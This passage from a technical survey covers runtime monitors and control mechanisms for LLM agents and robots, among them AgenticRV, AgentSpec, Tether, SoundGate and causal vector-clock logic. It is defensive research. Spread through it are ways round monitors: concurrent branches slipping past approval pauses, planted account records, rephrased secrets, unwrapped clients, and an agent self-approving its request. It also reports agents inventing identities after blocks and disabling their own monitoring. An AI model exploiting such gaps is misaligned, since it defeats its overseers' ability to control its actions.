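where **O**ₖ *p* means that *p* was true at most *k* steps ago. Each tool request that the adapter holds counts as a step, and so does each successful completion of a tool. Ferrando chose the limits of six and three for testing, and a real deployment would need its own.

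The value *approval* becomes true only when the application's own approval check succeeds. Reelay's input does not change if the model writes that someone has approved the repair. An injected sentence could therefore cause the model to request the repair, but it could not make *approval* true.

An ordinary Python program checks the reports. It compares the destination with a list of permitted hosts and searches the text for a marker that stands for a secret. It returns "ok", "unsafe_destination" or "secret_content", and AgenticRV translates these into the standard verdicts too. The decision manager uses only the translated verdicts and details such as priority and timeouts, so an engineer can replace Reelay without changing the decision policy. Ferrando proves that the reaction stays the same as long as the replacement produces the same translated responses, including any failures.

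The owner also has to decide whether AgenticRV releases or blocks a request when a monitor crashes or takes too long. Blocking is safer for a destructive repair, but a broken monitor can then stop the agent's work.

Some setup is specific to each application. For the incident-response agent, Ferrando wrote a 57-line abstraction with a 15-line helper, and 76 lines to connect Reelay. AgenticRV does not derive any of this code from a written requirement.

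### Whether a monitor has enough information

Projection protects private data, but it can also remove something the monitor needs. Ferrando gives an exact test for this. Let *τ* be a history of events, *obs*(*τ*) the part that reaches the monitor, and *b*(*τ*) the correct answer for that history. The observation suffices if, for all histories *τ* and *τ*′ that can occur,

*obs*(*τ*) = *obs*(*τ*′) ⇒ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′).

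A correct monitor is possible exactly when all histories that look the same to it require the same answer. If two such histories require different answers, the monitor will be wrong about one of them, however good its programming. The condition does not provide a method for building a correct monitor.

Ferrando tried this on an agent with an approval tool in LangGraph and a reporting tool behind an MCP server. Each report needed approval for its own incident. A script requested eight reports, six unsafe and two safe. The monitors blocked all the unsafe reports and released both safe ones when they had events from both sources and the incident identifiers.

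Missing information can make a monitor too lenient or too strict, depending on what is missing. When Ferrando removed the identifiers from the temporal monitor's input, approval for incident A looked the same as approval for incident B, and one unsafe report went out. In another run, the temporal monitor received only the MCP events, which contained no evidence of approval, so it blocked both legitimate reports along with the unsafe ones.

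Removing events that seem irrelevant can change a rule's meaning. Reelay measures the age of an approval in steps, so if the developer filters out the diagnostic steps, an old approval appears more recent. A developer who changes the filter to save time may unknowingly relax the rule.

*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against written requirements, such as a ban on network access. The monitor treats anything missing from the record as not having happened. This is valid only if the record is complete, which is especially important for rules that forbid an action. The monitor also converts different forms of the same action into one kind of event, since an agent may read a file through a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request.

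### Rejected attempts and completed effects

When a monitor blocks the unapproved repair, the repair does not happen, but the agent has still attempted it. Suppose the owner wrote the rule as

**G** ¬*unapproved_request*,

where **G** again means "at every point of the run". After one unapproved request, this property has failed for the whole run. If the policy blocks requests whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will also block a later repair that has proper approval. An owner may want the agent to stop like this after one mistake, but the later requests are not necessarily unsafe.

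AgenticRV's Reelay monitor checks whether the current request is acceptable given the relevant history. So in Ferrando's tests, the agent could still send a public report after the monitors had rejected a secret one. Clearing a monitor's memory after each rejection would work less well, because it would also erase approvals and withdrawals of approval. Owners can record bad attempts in a separate audit monitor.

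*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction in a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The paper proves in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a denied action leaves the monitor's security state unchanged. An agent therefore cannot gain privileges or change the sensitivity labels on its files through requests that the monitor refuses.

The agent also needs to know about the refusal. *Kairos* (2026) points out that the agent may otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. A robot's planner can infer from the vehicle's movement that ROSRV changed its command, but a language agent usually gets no such feedback after a blocked email. Without a notice, it might tell the user that it sent the email.

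### The conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate in AgenticRV prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point where an adapter holds the request for a decision.
- Checks and effects occur one at a time, so each check uses the effects that have actually happened.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe request before the adapter releases it.
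- Blocking works whenever a monitor rejects a request or fails.

To prove this, let *L* be the set of safe sequences of effects, *u* the sequence completed so far and *x* the effect the agent requests. At the start, *u* is empty and therefore safe. If the adapter blocks *x*, *u* does not change. If the adapter releases *x*, the monitor has found that *ux*, the old sequence followed by *x*, belongs to *L*. The completed sequence therefore remains safe at every step.

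*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a comparable result for a monitor that checks an agent's effects. Neither proof assumes anything about how the model behaves, which is a considerable strength because nobody can predict what a model will request after it reads a stranger's web page. The assumptions concern ordinary software, which engineers can inspect and test, though they may still make mistakes.

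Parallel work can easily break the condition that checks and effects occur one at a time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, the pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval. An action in a parallel branch could take effect while the person was still deciding, so a rejection could come too late.

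In Khan's tests, models produced plans with this structure up to 14% of the time. An action got past the monitor in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. The models did not produce such plans on more natural customer-service tasks, where they made their changes one after another. In everyday use, the fault may therefore appear only when a task or an injected instruction leads to parallel actions.

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through. It holds all of a run's effects during a pause and cancels those that the person rejects. In the customer-service tests, it added about a millisecond per change and refused no legitimate changes. It stopped every violation Khan had measured but, like AgenticRV, it cannot control actions that bypass it.

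Khan examined the frameworks' own approval pauses rather than AgenticRV's adapters, so the results do not show that AgenticRV has this fault. Ferrando's experiments do not rule it out either, because Ferrando sent requests one at a time and left concurrent checks to future work.

### Scripted tests and four runs with a model

In Ferrando's main experiment, a script chose the agent's actions. It ran seven sequences containing 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe, and repeated them with different monitors switched on. The monitors blocked none of the 28 safe requests in any run.

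| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that went ahead |
| --- | --- |
| No monitor | All six |
| Reelay alone | Two |
| The report monitor alone | Two |
| Reelay and the report monitor | None |

Reelay alone missed a report to an unapproved destination, which was not in its input. It also missed a secret report that the application had wrongly classified as harmless. The report monitor caught both but missed one repair without approval and another with an approval that was too old.

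In the most useful of these cases, a report was misclassified. Reelay applied its rule correctly to the false value, much as a robot's speed monitor would use a faulty sensor reading to approve a command. The report monitor caught the mistake because it checked the raw text instead of the classification.

The experiment shows that two quite different monitors can control one agent together. It gives little evidence of how often they would protect a real agent, because Ferrando wrote both the rules and the requests that broke them. The check for secrets, for example, looks for one fixed string, and a model could easily express a secret in other words.

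Ferrando also compared Reelay's verdicts with those of a separate Python program on every sequence of up to four steps from a set of six events. The two agreed in all 5,910 comparisons. In another 35 cases with varying ages for the approval and the checkpoint, Reelay applied the limits exactly.

Only four runs used a language model, a small version of Llama 3.2. One run completed the repair and the report safely. In two others, the monitor blocked the repair, once because approval was missing and once because the approval was out of date. In the fourth, the repair went ahead, but the monitor blocked a report that contained a secret. The surrounding software limited the model to actions that made sense at each point. Ferrando presents these runs as illustrations of the mechanism, and they are too few to support any claim about rates.

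Monitoring added little delay. A LangGraph agent with one trivial step took 0.22 milliseconds by itself, 0.92 with the adapter but no monitors, and 1.33 with one monitor. A single guarded tool took 0.30 milliseconds without monitors and 1.17 with eight. Narrow projections reduced the delay for an event with 256 kilobytes of data, where passing only the header added 0.13 milliseconds, compared with 0.25 for passing the whole event.

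A sixfold slowdown would matter on a busy robot topic but is minor compared with a model's response time. The figures leave out Reelay's own computation, because the test monitors returned an answer immediately, as well as network delays and the effect of running several tasks at once.

### AgentSpec and its rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, took a different approach. Whereas AgenticRV accepts monitors written in any language, they designed one language for all rules. For the roof-inspection agent, an owner could write:

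```
rule @check_recipient
trigger
    send_email
check
    !is_homeowner
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule applies when the agent is about to send an email. If the recipient is not the homeowner, AgentSpec asks the user whether to continue. The owner supplies this check, `is_homeowner`, as a small Python function. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the task, run a predefined action, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan something else.

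AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. It can check rules before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes, but only the first check can prevent the action.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec more broadly than Ferrando tested AgenticRV. In the first experiment, they gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions and reported that their rules detected risks in over 90% of cases. Their detailed results list 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent had not followed the risky instruction and its code lacked the bug in question. The researchers inspected the flagged programs themselves and let 58 run because they seemed harmless.

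In the second experiment, a language model controlled a simulated household robot. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. Such a list works because a household simulation has a limited number of objects, but an agent that browses the web has no comparable list of everything it might encounter.

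AgentSpec also enforced traffic laws in all eight scenarios of a driving simulation. This result is weaker evidence about language agents, because the driving software, Apollo, does not use a language model to choose its actions.

Evaluating a rule took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of 25.4 seconds for the code agent and 9.82 seconds for the household robot. The delay is much longer if a person or a language model has to decide what to do.

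Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for these tests by hand, and also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write some. The rules o1 wrote caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad. A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

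A later test suggests that even good rules apply only to the tasks they were written for. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) developed AgentSpec-style rules for several task suites, such as banking and travel. A rule caught essentially every attack that led to a forbidden action on its own suite, but almost none on the others, because the tools and permitted recipients differed. The paper proposes a competing detector, but the result is what one would expect from rules that name particular tools.

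### Blocking too late or too often

Some harms build up through actions that are each acceptable. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. A rule that triggers after ten minutes detects the violation only after it has happened, so Wang and Wei, together with their AgentSpec co-authors, built a monitor that predicts violations.

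ProbGuard records 30 runs of a task and reduces each moment to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From these it estimates the probability of moving from one situation to another. During a new run, it calculates

*P*(no unsafe situation ever follows | the current situation)

and intervenes if the result falls below a threshold *θ*. With *θ* = 0.9, stopping the robot reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. Warning the model and letting it plan again preserved more of the robot's usefulness, with 14.07% unsafe runs and 47.74% completion.

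Blocking an unsafe action also does not ensure that an agent finishes the job safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that models sometimes invent a user's identity to get past a check, or find another unsafe route after a monitor blocks the first. A robot's planner may also try again after a refusal, but it has far fewer ways to reach the same result. Developers should therefore measure both whether a block succeeds and what the agent does next.

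### Operations outside both designs

A developer can configure AgenticRV to hold calls to wrapped tools, MCP requests and outgoing A2A messages, but it can only observe results, status updates and the steps inside a LangGraph agent through reports. An adapter in passive mode cannot stop an MCP request, even if it reports the request before it runs.

In LangGraph, several steps can each return changes that the framework merges into the agent's shared state. AgenticRV can record a step's inputs and outputs, but one gap is that it does not guard every merge. A misleading summary could therefore enter the shared state without any decision to allow or block it, and a monitor could intervene only when the summary led to a tool call.

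AgenticRV also misses any client that the developer has not wrapped. If part of the agent's code opens its own connection to an MCP server, its requests bypass the adapter. In Ferrando's example, the agent contacts its model over a plain HTTP connection, so AgenticRV produces no events for those model calls. That gap is harmless, but the same gap for a payment would invalidate the prevention proof.

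AgenticRV is more limited when another company runs the agent. It can hold the message that delegates a route to the travel company, but A2A hides the travel agent's tools, so AgenticRV can't observe or block them. A cancellation is only a request, and the other agent may receive it too late.

AgentSpec has similar gaps because it depends on LangChain's main loop. It can inspect a tool call before it runs but not what the tool does afterwards. This limit matters most for tools that run code. AgentSpec's checks for the code agent examine the text of a program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

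Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, instead checks what a program does. It runs each shell command on a temporary copy of the file system and records the program's requests to the operating system. A proxy holds outgoing network traffic. Tether keeps the changes and releases the traffic only if the policy allows them. On recordings of coding agents, it blocked all 344 attacks that its methods could model and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs.

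*Kairos* also places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so the monitor can cover actions that the agent never declares as tool calls. Its position is similar to ros2probe's at a robot's network interface, except that ros2probe cannot block anything.

Neither approach can judge every action by its effects. If an agent has permission to edit a program, the operating system may be unable to distinguish a harmful edit from a helpful one. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the recordings in one benchmark and 22.1% in another require a language model to read the content. A model can make that judgement, but with the uncertainty that formal rules avoid.

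### Whether the agent can reach its monitor

A robot's planner normally has no tool for editing the monitor that checks its velocity commands, but a language agent can often run code and change files. If those files include the monitor's program or settings, the agent can disable the monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while working on other tasks.

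A reference monitor is a checker that handles every relevant action, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a language agent's monitor can meet this standard only if it runs outside the model. A rule in the prompt enters the model together with the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and the text may override the rule. A second language model used as a monitor has a milder form of the same weakness, because it still reads text that the agent can influence.

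The check therefore has to run in ordinary code, but that code also needs protection. Ferrando states that AgenticRV's projections do not isolate malicious Python code running in the same process. AgentSpec hooks into the agent's own LangChain program, so it probably also needs protection from outside that program. Both can restrain a model that only requests tool calls, but neither offers much assurance if a tool can modify the program containing the monitor.

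Separate processes and sandboxes offer stronger protection. VIGIL runs outside the agent, and SoundGate decides on effects in its own program. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the agent completely but cannot alter Tether or escape its sandbox. That assumption depends on the operating system, the file-system copy, the recording software and the network proxy, all of which the owner must trust. Tether's proofs cover only the policy and its handling of recorded actions, so a flaw in the operating system could still defeat Tether.

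A monitor that is farther from the agent also has less information about what an action means. In AgenticRV, the host can label a request as a report on a particular incident, but Tether receives only the operations that a command performs. When an agent searched a whole disk for a word, the search opened every file, including secret ones, and Tether blocked the agent's later actions because it had to treat every opened file as read by the agent.

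## Rules about the order of messages

A monitor that checks each request by itself would let an agent delete a document and then its backup, because deleting either copy does little harm while the other exists. After both deletions, the document is lost. Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 cases of this kind for *STAC*, in which no tool call looks harmful until the last. The eight agents they tested, including one that used GPT-4.1, made the harmful final call in 91.2% of cases on average.

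Robots can fail in the same way, as the simulated robot did when it opened its gripper while driving and dropped its box. A monitor can catch such failures only if its rules refer to earlier messages.

### One rule in words and in symbols

Suppose the owner of the incident-response agent wants no external report to go out unless someone approved it earlier. Past-time temporal logic, which has operators for earlier events, can state the rule:

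**G**(*report* ⇒ **O** *approval*).

This means that at every point of the run, if the agent requests a report, an approval has arrived by then. The operator **O**, for "once", has no step limit here, unlike the **O**₆ in AgenticRV's repair rule. The monitor needs to store only one bit rather than the whole history, because **O** *approval* is true now if an approval has just arrived or if **O** *approval* was true one step ago.

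Under this rule an approval never lapses, even if the owner withdraws it. The operator **S**, for "since", solves this problem:

**G**(*report* ⇒ (¬*withdrawal* **S** *approval*)).

The inner brackets mean that an approval arrived at some point and no withdrawal has arrived since. This is true now if an approval has just arrived, or if it was true one step ago and no withdrawal has just arrived. The two rules give different verdicts on this short run:

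| Step | Event | **O** *approval* | ¬*withdrawal* **S** *approval* | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent collects diagnostics | false | false | No report to check |
| 2 | The agent requests a report | false | false | Both rules block it |
| 3 | The owner approves | true | true | No report to check |
| 4 | The agent requests a report | true | true | Both rules allow it |
| 5 | The owner withdraws the approval | true | false | No report to check |
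| 6 | The agent requests a report | true | false | The first rule allows it, the second blocks it |

The requests at steps 2, 4 and 6 may be identical, so a check on the request alone would have to give all three the same result.

A monitor can always check a rule about the past at the moment of the request. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) also use rules about the future, such as one that every search must eventually lead to a citation. The monitor can check this rule only once the run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows, and every model did worst at calling tools in the right overall order. Five of the seven followed the rules better when the monitor blocked a wrong call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four models, because they had no chance to recover.

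The basic operators treat each event as true or false, so they cannot limit a rate over a moving period, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, points out. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits and variables, and some of its monitors can also count. With MFOTL, the owner can require an approval for the same incident *i* that is at most 24 hours old:

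**G** ∀*i* (*report*(*i*) ⇒ **O**[0, 24 h] *approval*(*i*)).

### Which message came first

These rules assume a single sequence of events. When components run in parallel, a monitor can arrange their messages in at least three ways:

- Delivery order is the order in which messages reach the monitor. AgenticRV uses it, according to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, and does not reconstruct causal order.
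- Timestamp order follows the times that senders attach to their messages, as in ROSMonitoring 2.0. It is reliable across components only if their clocks agree.
- Causal order places one event before another only if the first could have influenced the second. This requires a link between them: one component did both in turn, or one event is the sending of a message and the other its receipt, or a series of such steps connects them. Events without a link have no causal order.

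DDS lets robot developers order data by reception time or by a timestamp from the source. According to ROS's *Enum DestinationOrderQosPolicyKind*, subscribers that order by reception time can end up with different final values, while ordering by source timestamp gives them all the same one.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) explains causal order with an example of automated code review. In a variation on that example, a test runner tests a patch, an orchestrator forwards messages, and a committer decides whether to merge the patch into the main program.

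1. The required checks succeed, and the test runner sends "passed" to the orchestrator.
2. A later check fails, and the test runner sends "failed" directly to the committer, which receives it at once.
3. The orchestrator forwards "passed", which reaches the committer second.

If a test runner sends "passed" and then "failed", but the messages arrive in reverse order, a monitor that relies on delivery order treats "passed" as the newest result and allows the committer to merge a patch that has failed. The test runner's timestamps would give the right order if the orchestrator preserved them. They would not help the monitor order the test runner's results relative to those of a security scanner whose clock runs several seconds fast.

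### Causal Past Logic

Bollig's Causal Past Logic states rules about the information that has reached a component, directly or through others. It is part of ZipperGen, a framework for workflows in which several language agents cooperate. The committer's rule for the tests is

@TestRunner.*candidate* = *candidate* ∧ @TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) **S** *status* = passed).

@TestRunner refers to the latest event at the test runner that the committer could know about. The first half requires that event to concern the patch the committer is considering. The second half requires that, in the test runner's history up to that event, the tests passed and did not fail or restart afterward. The full rule has two matching conditions for the security scan.

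Each component keeps a vector clock, a list with one number for every component. Its own number counts its own events, and the others count the events at each other component that could have affected it. Every message carries the sender's list and the values that the rules use. The receiver updates its record of a component only if the message has a higher number for that component.

In the example, suppose the test runner had counted 4 events when it sent "passed" and 7 when it sent "failed". The committer receives "failed" first and records the number 7. When the forwarded message arrives, it may contain new information about the orchestrator, but its number for the test runner is still 4, so the committer keeps "failed" as the latest result and blocks the merge.

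Bollig proved in Lean that the verdict each component computes matches the logic's definition. The proof assumes that each receiver gets the list and values exactly as the sender attached them, so it does not cover a component that falsifies them. For the code-review rule with four components, monitoring took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of components rose from 2 to 32. Even 17 kilobytes is small for agents that exchange messages at the pace of a language model.

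Causal Past Logic evaluates a decision by the information available to the agent making it, so it can allow a decision that turns out badly. In Bollig's original example, the committer has received "passed", and the message about a later failure is still on its way. A monitor with a log of all messages in the order they were sent would block the merge. Causal Past Logic allows it, because the committer could not have known about the failure. This is fair to the committer, but an owner who mainly wants to keep broken patches out would prefer the log-based monitor. Without such a log, the committer has to wait for the test runner to confirm its latest result before merging.

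The approach is much older than language agents. Bollig adapted the logic from one that Sen, Vardhan and colleagues designed for distributed programs in general (*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*, 2004). The method in *Online Efficient Predictive Safety Analysis of Multithreaded Programs* (Sen, Roşu and Agha) also uses vector clocks to check every order of events consistent with causality, so it can predict a violation from a run in which none occurred.

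People may not have to write the formulas themselves. Bollig asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, to build two small workflows from written descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one attempt, Codex first applied "since" to the wrong component's history, and its own tests revealed the mistake.

### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules to existing records of agents under attack, including those from STAC and AgentDojo. It replays the records through MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). No agent ran during the study, so the results show which runs a monitor would flag but not how an agent would respond to a refusal.

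The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing devices and settings. A script sorted tool calls into these kinds by looking for certain words in their names. The researchers then wrote two narrower rules, which flag a payment or an email only if its recipient is missing from earlier account or contact records. The AgentDojo figures below come from runs with GPT-4o and count only attacks that succeeded.

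| Rules | Records | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | None in the collection |
| All five general rules | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Payment without approval | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown recipient | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Data sent out without approval | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
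| Email to an unknown recipient | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Temporal logic added little to the general rules. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky kind, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same. Ordinary banking tasks also involve moving money, so in AgentDojo's banking section the five rules together flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. The researchers consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls.

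The narrower rules do depend on history, and they removed many false alarms while missing only a few more attacks than the general rules. The banking figures for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but the effect also appeared with other models. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the narrower rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged.

To apply the payment rule, the monitor has to determine where a recipient's account number came from. The first version accepted any text formatted like an account record, whatever its source. When the researchers planted such text, the monitor missed 94% of the attacks it had previously caught in the banking runs. The repaired version treats a recipient as known only if a lookup by the agent returned the account number. Planted text then changed no verdicts, and the repair did not affect detection or false alarms. The two versions performed identically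 on records without planted text, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

Most records lack the information that such rules need. Only 6 of the 483 STAC cases contain an explicit approval, and neither STAC nor AgentDojo has timestamps, session identifiers or labels for which sources to trust. Approvals could not occur in AgentDojo, because the user sends one message and never replies. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many a monitor would catch.

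Because the timestamps were missing, the researchers tested time limits only on logs they had written themselves. One rule allowed an agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one after 48 hours. The test confirms that the monitor handles time correctly, but not that the rule would stop real attacks. For future collections, the researchers propose recording twelve fields per event, including its time, actor, source, approval and session.

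### One obligation, three monitors

Written obligations often combine order with other conditions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each obligation into up to three parts and checks each part with a separate monitor. The spatial monitor covers where vehicles and data may go, the temporal monitor covers order and time limits, and the semantic monitor covers the content of text.

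One of their examples is an agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and orders the crossing. Each of these calls is acceptable by itself, but the crossing breaks the rule if a note on the cargo list mentions ammunition. To block the crossing, the monitors have to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier marking and the content of the note.

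The spatial part needs its own monitor because an agent can open new channels for data during a run. A patient's record is at risk if any series of open channels leads to a forbidden place. The researchers show that no single MFOTL formula can express this condition for networks of every size.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The most severe verdict determines the result. The two "presumably" verdicts come from the semantic monitor when it relies on a list of suspicious words. The owner decides whether a presumed violation blocks the call or goes to a person for review.

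| Monitors switched on | Attacks that succeeded, out of nine | Harmless runs refused, out of nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0 |
| A check on each call, without history | 6 | 3 |
| Any one of the three monitors | 7 | 0 |
| The best pair | 3 | 0 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0 | 0 |

The check without history did badly in both columns because it could not take earlier approvals into account. The researchers designed the nine attacks around their own rules, so the table provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In 400 randomised variations, the three monitors together missed no attack and refused no harmless run, but these variations followed the same basic patterns. An attacker could also avoid the listed words by rephrasing the note.

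Another experiment tested whether the agent could still do its job with monitors in place. A simple planning program that ignored the rules on sharing records ran 400 simulated missions. Without monitors, it delivered the patient's record in every mission but broke the rules in 77% of them. With monitors, it broke no rules but delivered the record in only 85% of missions. In the rest, no permitted medical facility was within reach. A much smaller test used a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with injected instructions. The model reached a forbidden outcome in six of twelve runs without monitors and in none of twelve with them.

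Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around the monitors. They found that three tools could place a record in a forbidden location without going through the spatial check, even though the rule was correct. They extended the check to these tools and added a test that covers every tool that can place a record.

### What the developer of an agent has to supply

The logics used to monitor robots also work for language agents without changes. Saadat and colleagues list three past-time logics that ROSMonitoring can use for robots, and MonPoly read the records of language agents without modification. The formula for "no report without an earlier approval" could also be used to keep a robot arm still until an operator has cleared it to move.

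Trustworthy events are harder to identify in an agent than in a robot. A robot's developer can usually name the topic and field that carry an operator's clearance, but someone has to decide which of an agent's tool calls count as approval. The script in the replay study initially searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", so it counted any tool with "slack" in its name as an approval. This stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Correcting this and similar errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

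The monitor also has to check who issued an approval. In the evacuation study, the agent could at first call the tool that grants permission to release a record, so it could satisfy the rule by approving its own request. The repaired version records who issued each permission and ignores any that come from the agent.

Developers also have to link each event to a task. ROS 2 actions come with goal identifiers, but in Ferrando's test across LangGraph and MCP, the application itself had to attach the incident identifier. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* does not claim that AgenticRV can automatically separate concurrent tasks.

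Finally, people have to agree on what the rules should require. Tests could establish a safe speed for the simulated Mars rover, but they can't determine how long an approval should stay valid, so each organisation has to choose its own limit.

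## Tracking where information came from

In the replay study, a rule about payments worked only after the monitor checked where the recipient's account number had come from. Information-flow control generalises this check. It labels data, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go.

Access control limits who may read a message but not what the reader does with it afterwards. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines information-flow control by what data may influence, and whom it may reach, once someone has access. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two uses of labels. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data, such as a private photograph, away from people who should not have it. Integrity labels keep untrusted data, such as a forecast that might contain an injected instruction, from influencing important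 actions.

Suppose the small robot gets a camera. The camera program publishes raw images. A converter subscribes to them and publishes smaller copies on a topic that any program may read, and a logger stores those copies. Every program follows its SROS2 permissions, but the logger now has pictures of people's homes that the camera's owner never agreed to share with it. In *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2*, Pandya, Kumar and colleagues use a similar example to show that neither ROS 2 nor SROS2 lets a publisher control its data beyond the first subscriber.

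### Labels and keys in Picaros

Pandya and colleagues presented a remedy, Picaros, in 2024. In Picaros a label is a set of tags, and by default each tag combines the name of a program with the name of a topic. Developers already choose topic names that describe the data, so they have little labelling left to do. If *L*(*x*) is the label of *x*, Picaros enforces two rules:

- A program may read a message only if *L*(message) ⊆ *L*(program).
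- A message that a program publishes must satisfy *L*(program) ⊆ *L*(message).

Once the converter has read a camera image, everything it publishes therefore has the camera's tag too.

Someone has to check these rules, and ROS 2 has no central component to do so. If the sender checked them, it would need to know the current label of every recipient. If the receiver checked them, the readable image would already be in the memory of a program that might be hostile. Picaros instead uses attribute-based encryption, in which a message opens only for someone with a key for every attribute that the sender has listed. The attributes here are the tags:

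1. The camera encrypts each image under its own tag and publishes it.
2. The converter receives the encrypted image but has no key for the tag. The Picaros code in its ROS 2 library asks the camera for one.
3. The camera checks the converter's identity using SROS2 certificates, and code written by the camera's developer decides whether to agree.
4. If it agrees, the camera sends two keys. One decrypts images and belongs to the converter alone. Picaros uses the other to encrypt everything the converter publishes from then on.
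5. The logger receives the smaller copies but cannot open them without asking the camera.

The camera can also approve a declassifier, a trusted program that may remove the tag. For example, the declassifier might be a scrubber that blurs faces. The camera gives the scrubber the decryption key but not the encryption key, so the scrubber can read the images and publish blurred versions that the logger can open.

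Each program issues the keys for its own tags, so Picaros needs no central authority for labels, although it still relies on SROS2 certificates for identities. The encryption scheme ties each decryption key to one program, which prevents two programs from combining their keys to open a message that neither could open alone. A program could still share a key with another program, so Picaros keeps the keys in memory that the program's own code cannot read.

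### The price of Picaros and its gaps

The encryption is slow. Pandya and colleagues measured how long a message took to cross three sample robot systems from the company iRobot:

| System | Programs that add a tag | Delay with SROS2 | Delay with Picaros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, 10 nodes | 1 | 0.85 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Sierra Nevada, 10 nodes | 1 | 0.94 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Mont Blanc, 20 nodes | 1 | 1.34 ms | 61.3 ms |
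| Mont Blanc, 20 nodes | 4 | 1.34 ms | 115.0 ms |
| Mont Blanc, 20 nodes | 7 | 1.34 ms | 316.9 ms |

Every program in the chain must decrypt and re-encrypt the message once for each tag, so if each program adds a tag, the work grows with the square of the chain's length. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the top speed of the TIAGo, covers almost half a metre in 317 milliseconds. Picaros is therefore better suited to stored camera images than to the velocity topic. Picaros also used 13% to 62% more memory and 4.5% to 11% more power than SROS2.

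Picaros handles only confidentiality, so it could not mark the position from a faulty object tracker as untrustworthy. It cannot withdraw a key directly, so the owner of a tag has to create new keys and send them to every program that should keep access. Pandya and colleagues exclude attacks that take over the operating system or exploit memory errors in a program.

The tags apply only to messages sent through ROS 2. A converter with its own internet connection could upload the images directly, so the camera should refuse keys to network-facing programs. In their case study, Pandya and colleagues withhold the camera's keys from a network-facing monitoring tool, which can open only scrubbed images. Picaros does not check whether the scrubber removed the faces.

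### FORGE and its graph of events

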